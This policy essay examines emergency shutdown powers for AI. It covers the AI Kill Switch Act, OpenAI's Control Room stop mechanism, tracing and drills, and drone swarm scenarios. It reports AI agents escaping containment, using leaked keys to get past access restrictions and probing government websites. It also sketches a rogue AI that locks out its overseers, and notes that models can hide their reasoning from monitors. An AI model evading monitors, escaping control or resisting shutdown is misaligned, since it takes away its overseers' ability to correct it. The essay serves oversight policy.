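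In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to break out of weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading what a model writes as it thinks.

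These tests measured what models can do on request, so they don't show that models hide things unprompted, and OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape quickly. But a shutdown order depends on somebody noticing the problem first, and the finding covers both of the things that monitors mainly read. A shutdown law that assumes developers will notice an escape within minutes could become out of date even if the switch itself doesn't change.

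A company can compensate for weaker evidence by making its monitors more sensitive, but staff then have more false alarms to check. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent jobs a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in a thousand. If each alert takes half an hour to check, these false alarms take 50 hours of staff time a day. If the more sensitive monitors wrongly flag one job in a hundred, checking takes 500 hours. The company would then have to hire many more reviewers, let them rush, or allow software to stop jobs without human approval.

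### Tracing it to a system

A laboratory that labels its jobs can trace activity to its source almost immediately. An outside victim sees only an account name and an internet address, and either can mislead. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used developers' keys they had found online to get Census Bureau data. Those requests could easily have looked to the bureau as if they came from the keys' owners. The attack on Hugging Face also involved compromised accounts, on four services.

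In September the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. Days later, OpenAI had still not confirmed that the agents were its own. The delay mattered little because the department found no evidence that the agents had affected its website or databases. But if the attack had been succeeding, an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to send the order to.

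Developers could shorten this step by keeping searchable logs of every outside address their agents contact. A victim could then send the time and target of an attack to each large developer, and each could check its logs within minutes. Information can also be slow to get from developers to victims. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records.

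### Delivering the order

A shutdown order has to reach someone who can act on it at any hour. That person also needs a way to check that it is genuine, since otherwise a criminal who could imitate the Secretary could take a company offline with a phone call. They can check by calling back on a number agreed in advance, which takes a minute or two.

An unclear order can delay a shutdown. The Commerce Department's June letter told Anthropic to exclude foreigners, which the company had no reliable way to do, so it had to work out a response before it could switch anything off. If officials and developers agreed in advance on a short list of standard orders, such as "suspend this model's use of tools", engineers could prepare for each one and start as soon as it arrived.

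### Stopping the model's output

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job at the company in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring system stops a job by sending Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of each permission. OpenAI is working to make it immediate.

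If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", meaning it refuses every request until Control Room is working again. If the design works, a model that attacked Control Room would cut off its own output.

During September's escape, a person acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot, and someone had to stop the run by hand two and a half hours later. With a switch that took 35 seconds to work, the person who acknowledged the alert could have ended the run within 19 minutes. At 100 tokens a second, an agent can write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for a short program, and 900,000 in two and a half hours.

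The same switch would have shortened July's breach of nearly two weeks by only two and a half hours, or about 1 per cent. OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, so the figure excludes the time before that decision, which can be thousands of times as long.

Refusing a model's requests also does not stop programs it has already started or disable passwords it has stolen. Engineers have to end those programs, cancel the passwords and block the connections separately. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but not the models the company serves to the public. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI has other procedures for taking those down.

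### Saving records and restoring service

Stopping a job by blocking its output can leave its files and memory in place, while cutting the power may erase them. Investigators need them to learn whether the agent made copies or left programs elsewhere. *Loss of Oversight*, written by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, treats investigating incidents as part of overseeing AI, alongside auditing models before release and monitoring them in use. Investigation is also harder when models reason without writing anything down, because the logs would record what an agent did but not why.

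Restoring service takes longest because the company has to find the fault, fix it and persuade someone that the fix works. It could return the model to 1 per cent of users, watch for a day and then expand access. After a government order, officials would also have to agree to the restart, and engineers would have little evidence to show them if they had not saved the records.

### Copies that an order does not reach

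A developer can switch off only the copies of a model that it controls. Anthropic, for instance, could not shut down the models that the Pentagon had installed. The same could be true for any customer that runs a model on its own machines, and a developer under a shutdown order would have to ask each of these customers to comply. A law could require developers to keep a list of every such installation and let officials send orders directly to the operators.

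A thief or an escaped agent could make copies that aren't on any list. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Someone with access could copy it in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, or in about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second one. In September the escaped model only contacted an outside chatbot, but the two and a half hours after the failed shutdown would have been long enough to copy a model of that size over the faster connection. Developers can gain time at little expense by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold their models' weights.

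Open-weight models are the clearest gap. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that the AI Kill Switch Act as written would not affect them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He said that once a developer has published a model, people take it and can change whatever they want, so officials cannot work with the company to fix it. He did not rule out making these models "part of the alert system" later.

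An alert would at least let hospitals and banks prepare. Officials could also ask websites to remove the download and cloud companies to stop running the model. Just holding a trillion-parameter model in memory takes about 13 H100 chips, which many users would have to rent. But anyone who owned two ordinary servers could keep running it, and smaller models need much less hardware. These measures would reduce the number of copies in use, perhaps greatly, but they wouldn't let anyone stop the rest.

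Some of these models also come from abroad. Lieu spoke while Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with the best American models. The Secretary could order an American company to shut down its servers in another country, but a foreign developer with no American business could ignore such an order.

### Hospitals, utilities and other users

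OpenAI's customers experienced something like an unannounced shutdown on 21 November 2026. In *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*, Faisal (2026) reports that routine maintenance disabled two copies of a database used by the service that checks users' identities. For 211 minutes, requests to ChatGPT and to the company's interface for businesses failed at rates of up to 75 per cent. The outage affected conversations, logins, searches and file uploads.

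The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, more than 120 times as long. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records can probably manage for an afternoon with extra staff, but over 18 days it would have to postpone other work. A utility that had let a model schedule its repairs might no longer employ people who knew how to schedule them.

Customers can switch to another company's model only if that company has spare capacity. Suppose one developer handles 40 per cent of all business requests, and its rivals handle the other 60 per cent and have room for a tenth more than they handle now. Their spare capacity would equal 6 per cent of all requests, which is only 15 per cent of the stopped developer's work. Somebody would have to decide in advance that hospitals and power companies get that capacity first. If the fault is confined to the developer's new model, one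 of its older models is a better fallback because the hardware is already there.

Officials will hesitate to order a shutdown if they believe it will harm patients, and the delay gives an agent that is still loose more time. Tested fallbacks therefore make the order easier to issue as well as less harmful.

### The case against a mandatory switch

Critics argue that the law would create a new target for attackers. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls the required switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberately built-in weakness. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in that access system. The article warns that mandatory switches would add a point of failure to banking, power and water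 systems as AI agents spread through them. It also suggests that foreign governments would not want to run American agents that a laboratory can turn off remotely.

The article concedes that the comparison is limited because the Clipper Chip exposed private messages, while a kill switch could only take a service offline. Another difference is that a company hosting a model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June without any such law, so the Act would mostly regulate an existing ability. Foreign customers had reason to worry about that ability before Lieu introduced his bill.

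Still, a fast central switch is a more useful target for an attacker than a slow procedure involving several teams. A system that fails closed, meaning it stops whenever the switch fails, is especially exposed because an intruder can stop everything that depends on it by crashing the switch. OpenAI can accept that risk for research, where an outage means lost time. At a hospital that relied on such a system, any fault in the switch would cause an outage. Letting the model continue when the switch fails avoids this, but a rogue model could then avoid shutdown by breaking the switch. A reasonable compromise is to fall back to an older, more limited model whenever the switch stops responding.

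Graded orders reduce the danger from intruders as well as from overcautious officials. One engineer's credentials might be enough to slow a model down, while a full shutdown would need two people using separate devices. Someone who stole one set of credentials could then slow the model but not cause a national outage.

Another criticism is that a switch comes too late. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A switch would not land those planes safely, and controllers would need backup equipment that does not rely on AI. But in the same scenario the AI is still trying to take down the electricity grid, and stopping it would prevent that second disaster.

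The changed passwords are a problem only if the switch relies on servers that the model controls. Engineers can put the switch on a separate network where the model has no account, and keep a way to cut the model's power or network connection by hand. They would have to check this separation regularly, since the September escape began with a gap in DNS filtering.

Legal duties can also lead companies to do only what the law requires. The Act would require a company to be able to shut down a model, but it sets no time limit. A developer whose procedure takes four hours would comply as fully as one whose system takes 35 seconds, and its lawyers might advise against spending more. CISA could reduce this problem by setting a maximum time for each kind of order and shortening it as the best companies improve.

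CyberScoop proposes mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead of an off switch, and notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has not finished its security standards for agents. These measures would probably prevent more incidents than a switch could stop, but they would not help an official deal with an agent that has already escaped. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies need a switch before deployment too, and that making it reliable is harder than providing one.

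### What rehearsal adds

The British amendment would make data centres hold regular emergency exercises and maintain secure channels to the minister. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends similar preparation for AI incidents, including those in which people lose control of a system. It calls for CISA to update its incident-response playbooks with help from AI companies, and for government, industry and nonprofit groups to hold regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. It also recommends contingency plans for particular scenarios, so that officials don't have to design a policy during an incident.

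Tabletop exercises are good at exposing confusion between organisations. Participants might discover that the company's duty officer has no authority to stop a product, or that two agencies each expect the other to call. But a tabletop exercise would not have revealed that OpenAI's automatic shutdown would fail in September. Only a live drill can reveal that kind of failure. Engineers start a harmless job that behaves suspiciously and see whether the monitors and the switch stop it.

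Frequent drills are more likely to reveal intermittent faults, because equipment that usually works can pass a single test. If a switch fails one time in ten, a yearly drill has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault in a given year. Monthly drills have a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^12), and weekly drills are almost certain to reveal it. A live drill on a public service is riskier, but a company could start by moving 1 per cent of its customers to the fallback model for ten minutes, then expand the test if nothing broke. Hospitals could practise on a quiet morning.

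Egan and colleagues also call for a permanent process to review incidents and for contact with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond in real time. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A hotline that both governments had already tested would let U.S. officials explain what had happened and give Chinese engineers the information they needed to block the agents.

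### A capability that exists only on paper

An inspector should suspect that a company could not carry out an order if several of these signs are present:

- Engineers have never stopped a large running job in a drill, or they always know the date of the drill beforehand.
- The company reports how fast it can stop a model after a decision, but not how long its staff take to notice an incident and decide.
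- Nobody can produce a current list of where the model is running, including copies at cloud partners and customers.
- The switch shares accounts, passwords or servers with the systems that it is meant to stop.
- Monitoring leaves out whole categories of work because managers consider them low-risk.
- The only setting is off, so staff would have to take down every customer to disable one dangerous ability.
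- The person who can authorise a stop is hard to reach at night, or is responsible for meeting the model's release date.
- Important customers have no fallback, or have one that they have never used.
- Earlier drills found faults, and the next drill found the same ones.

The inspector could run an unannounced test by choosing a harmless job, asking the duty staff to stop it, and then asking for the logs. The inspector could learn more this way than from documents alone, which will not settle most of these points.

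## Testing the power on autonomous drone swarms

Drone swarms, which the Gladstone plan listed among possible AI weapons, are a hard test for a shutdown power. Engineers can stop a model in a data centre by blocking its output, but the drones in a swarm carry their own software and coordinate with each other, so there may be no central controller to switch off.

### How a swarm coordinates

In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each one three rules: keep clear of its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and steer towards the middle of the group around it. No bird led the flock, and no program planned its route.

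Drone swarms apply the same idea to real machines. Each drone has sensors, a radio and a small computer. Many times a second, it works out its position, receives the positions of the drones near it and calculates its next move. Drones searching a field can divide the work by each taking the nearest strip that no neighbour has claimed. If one crashes, its messages stop and the others cover its strip.

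Many systems are mixed, with a person or a ground computer setting the task and the drones handling the details. A light show with hundreds of drones is usually not a swarm, because each drone follows a path that a computer worked out before take-off. A light show can look like a swarm from the ground, but an operator can usually stop the show with one command.

### What swarms can do in 2026

The public demonstrations have been fairly small. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described ten quadcopters sending video to operators on the ground. The French company Thales has since begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator control a group of drones (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*). In July 2026, Airbus presented software that lets several drones share one AI in real time (Boero, 2026, *Bluffant, Airbus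 a fait voler des drones autonomes*). The Finnish company Patria followed in December with an AI-enabled system called SWARMR (Singsit, 2026, *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*).

Most of this evidence comes from manufacturers and state media, and Patria showed its system at a closed event. In March 2026, China's state television broadcast a full demonstration of a truck-launched swarm called Atlas. But CETC, a Chinese state-owned electronics group, has warned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat. CETC thinks evaluators should check abilities such as survivability, situational awareness and planning (Liang 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

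In war, cheap drones have done great damage without much coordination. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 with 117 drones hidden in lorries, a pilot flew each one. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes, claimed by Iran or its allied militias, that had damaged 26 military bases and other sites with American equipment by the end of August 2026. Drones that coordinate with each other have been used on a smaller scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used one company's swarm software more than 100 times, usually with about three drones.

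No one has yet proven that a large swarm can keep coordinating while an enemy shoots at it and disrupts its radios. Reliable target selection is also unproven. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a successful Swedish test, but the test used a single drone that relied on a map a person had drawn.

### A swarm over a city

Suppose a company uses 50 drones to inspect roofs. After a faulty software update, the swarm leaves its work area and begins flying low over crowded streets. Small drones can usually fly for about half an hour, so anything officials do has to take effect within that time.

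Officials would first have to find out whose drones these are. American rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number and the location of their control station, so police with a suitable receiver might reach the operator in a few minutes. Officials couldn't yet send an order to an AI developer, because they wouldn't know whose model the drones were using, or whether the drones were using one.

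Ordering the operator to land the drones is the quickest remedy if they still accept that command. A distributed design can help, because the command may need to reach only a few drones, which pass it on to the rest. But the faulty update may have disabled the command, and landing immediately could put 50 drones on a busy road.

What an order to the AI developer would achieve depends on where the AI runs:

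- **On the drones.** The developer has no switch to turn off. It could write a corrected version, but hardly before the batteries ran out.
- **In a data centre, planning the mission.** A shutdown would stop new instructions. The drones would then do whatever the manufacturer had programmed for a lost connection, which might be to hover, return home or carry on.
- **Only in the workshop.** If engineers used a large model to help write the swarm's software, shutting that model down would have no effect on the flight.

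Even in the second case, a general shutdown would be a poor choice. Anthropic needed about four and a half hours to cut off its users in June, about nine times as long as the flight. A general shutdown would also take the model away from every other customer to affect 50 drones. Suspending the drone company's account would have the same effect on the drones, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to be able to suspend accounts. The drone manufacturer would probably fall outside the Act, because few such firms would meet its tests for computing cost and revenue.

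### Closing the airspace

Aviation officials could meanwhile order other aircraft out of the area. That would protect helicopters and airliners but would not stop the swarm, since a legal ban has no effect on a faulty drone. A flight ban is more useful when officials impose it in advance and need to tell hostile drones from lawful ones.

On Sunday 28 September 2025, Denmark banned all civilian drone flights from Monday to Friday, after drones appeared at military sites overnight, following a week of other suspicious flights (Silk (2025), in *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*). European leaders were about to meet in Copenhagen. Military, police and emergency drones could still fly. The transport minister, Thomas Danielsen, said the ban would remove the risk that "hostile drones can be confused with legal ones" (Kravchenko, in *Denmark closes airspace to civilian drones for several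 days*). Offenders faced fines or up to two years in prison, according to Arise News' *Denmark Bans Civilian Drones Ahead Of EU Summit After Security Threats*.

The ban ended on 3 October as planned. Its effect on hostile flights is unknown and would be hard to isolate, because other measures were in place at the same time. OSW's *Drones over Denmark* (2025) reports that a coalition of ten countries helped Denmark, and that several hundred troops and advisers arrived with counter-drone equipment to secure Copenhagen's airport. Denmark also called up reservists and deployed an additional radar.

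The purpose was nonetheless sensible, and it resembles one argument for banning large training runs. If nobody may lawfully do something, inspectors who detect it don't have to work out whether it is harmless. Denmark needed that clarity for only five days, so the burden on lawful users was small.

### Bringing the drones down

Force is the only one of these powers that acts directly on a drone in the air. For years, American police mostly could not use it, because jamming a drone, taking over its controls or shooting it down could each break federal criminal laws, including those against computer hacking and destroying aircraft. Only a few federal agencies were exempt until President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. The act extended the exemption to trained state and local police and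 prison officers.

Few police officers can use this power yet. They must take a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama before they may bring down a drone. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so roughly one in 400 had sent an officer. In October, 29 governors from both parties asked for more training, according to Walsh's *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (2026).

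The procedures suit planned events better than emergencies. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that a local agency must notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation that might bring drones down, and submit its plan at least seven days before. An officer who has only the online qualification, which covers detection and warnings, may not bring a drone down "even in an emergency". In the example, a city without a trained team would probably have to wait for federal agents, who operate under separate rules.

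The Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124* also requires a trained officer to have a current sign that the specific "unmanned aircraft system or unmanned aircraft" poses a risk. A lawyer could argue that the swarm is one system, or that each of the 50 drones needs its own assessment. Officers must also use the least disruptive method that works, and may not act if falling debris would be more dangerous than the drone. These limits could rule out force against a swarm over a crowded street if it has not yet hurt anyone.

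The swarm's size also makes it harder to stop. If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, an average of five of the 50 will get through, and the chance of stopping them all is only 0.5 per cent (0.9^50). Even with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each drone, the chance of stopping them all is about 61 per cent.

Officials have used their powers widely against ordinary drones. During the 2026 World Cup, the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter no-drone zones around the venues and seized more than 700 (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). Operators risked fines of up to $100,000, confiscation and criminal charges (Holland & Knight, 2026). In August, an FBI team detected 41 unauthorised drones that were disrupting the emergency response to wildfires around Spokane, Washington (*FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting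 Wash. Wildfire Response*, 2026). This is good evidence that the powers work against individual pilots, but little evidence of how they would work against a coordinated swarm.

After the drones had landed, a regulator could tell the manufacturer to withdraw the update and ground every drone of that type. American aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. An order to an AI developer could also help if the fault lay in a model that several drone companies used.

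If somebody had launched the swarm as an attack, the same powers would work differently:

| Power | Faulty commercial swarm | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the operator | Ends the incident if the landing command works | Achieves nothing, because the attacker ignores it |
| Order to the AI developer | Stops new plans from a hosted model | The same, but only if the attacker depends on a hosted model |
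| Closing the airspace | Protects other aircraft | Also makes hostile drones easier to recognise, if officials close it beforehand |
| Counter-drone action | Stops some drones, with a risk from debris | The same, but with more reason to accept the risk |
| Grounding the type | Prevents a repeat | Does little |

### When the state owns the swarm

The most capable swarms may belong to the government that holds the emergency power. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November schedules the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise such a command. According to the memo, the defense secretary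 "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

A domestic shutdown power would hardly restrain such a command. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, orders go to companies from the Secretary of Homeland Security, who serves the same president as the defense secretary. Flight bans do not help either, because governments exempt their own aircraft, as Denmark did. A supplier can set limits in its contracts, but Hegseth had already tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare.

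Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, responded to that dispute by calling on the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit fully autonomous weapons by law. In the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he argued that these weapons could escalate a conflict by accident and would spread easily to terrorists and hostile states.

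A drone swarm is an autonomous weapon only if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to the definition in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. A swarm that only takes photographs falls outside this definition, and so does an armed one if a person approves every target. But approving targets gets harder as swarms grow. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 50 requests would need more than eight minutes, and a commander under attack might well decide to skip approval.

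On 21 November 2026, governments at a review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons in Geneva gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. By a campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

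Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a text to write, but the Autonomous Warfare Command could operate for more than a year before they finish it, and the same governments could still block a treaty.

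### Which rules swarms call for

The city scenario gives little support for a new power aimed at AI developers, because such a power would help only where a swarm depended on a hosted model. For example, if a company ran one shared AI in a data centre for many operators' drones, officials would want a quick way to suspend the drones' use of it, but they would not need to switch off a general-purpose model.

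The scenario is a much stronger argument for extending aviation and policing powers. A legislature could require every commercial swarm to have a landing command that works separately from its main software, and to respond safely if it loses its connection over a city. It could also let regulators ground a type of swarm immediately, and let trained police treat a swarm as a single threat. Congress has already set the local police powers to expire on 31 December 2031 unless it renews them (FCC (2026)).

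Military swarms need rules on the weapons themselves. Such rules could limit what states develop and sell, which no domestic emergency order would do, though they would not stop a terrorist who had already bought drones.

A compute threshold would affect very little of this, because the models that fit on a drone are small. Suppose a model needs 10 billion operations to analyse an image and about three times as many to learn from one. Training it on a million images, 300 times each, would take 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could complete in about six hours. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would permit training runs a million times larger, and even the MIRI agreement requires no report below 10^22 FLOP.

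A threshold low enough to cover this model would also ban an afternoon of computing on a single chip, along with much of medical imaging and university research, so swarms are a poor reason to choose a stricter ban. TIME reported that the Gladstone plan suggested an agency could explore blocking the publication of efficiency research to keep compute limits useful as methods improve. That would not help with on-board models, which are already far below any proposed threshold.

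A ban might still slow swarms indirectly by delaying more capable frontier models, which could write better control software or help train the small models. The size of this effect is uncertain, because engineers can do both with existing models.

A legislature that combines the two proposals should therefore not use the ban's threshold to decide which systems the emergency power covers, because a swarm could then injure people in a city while remaining outside both laws. The legislature could instead define the emergency power by the harm a system is causing, whatever the system's size, or leave swarms to aviation law and say so in the text.
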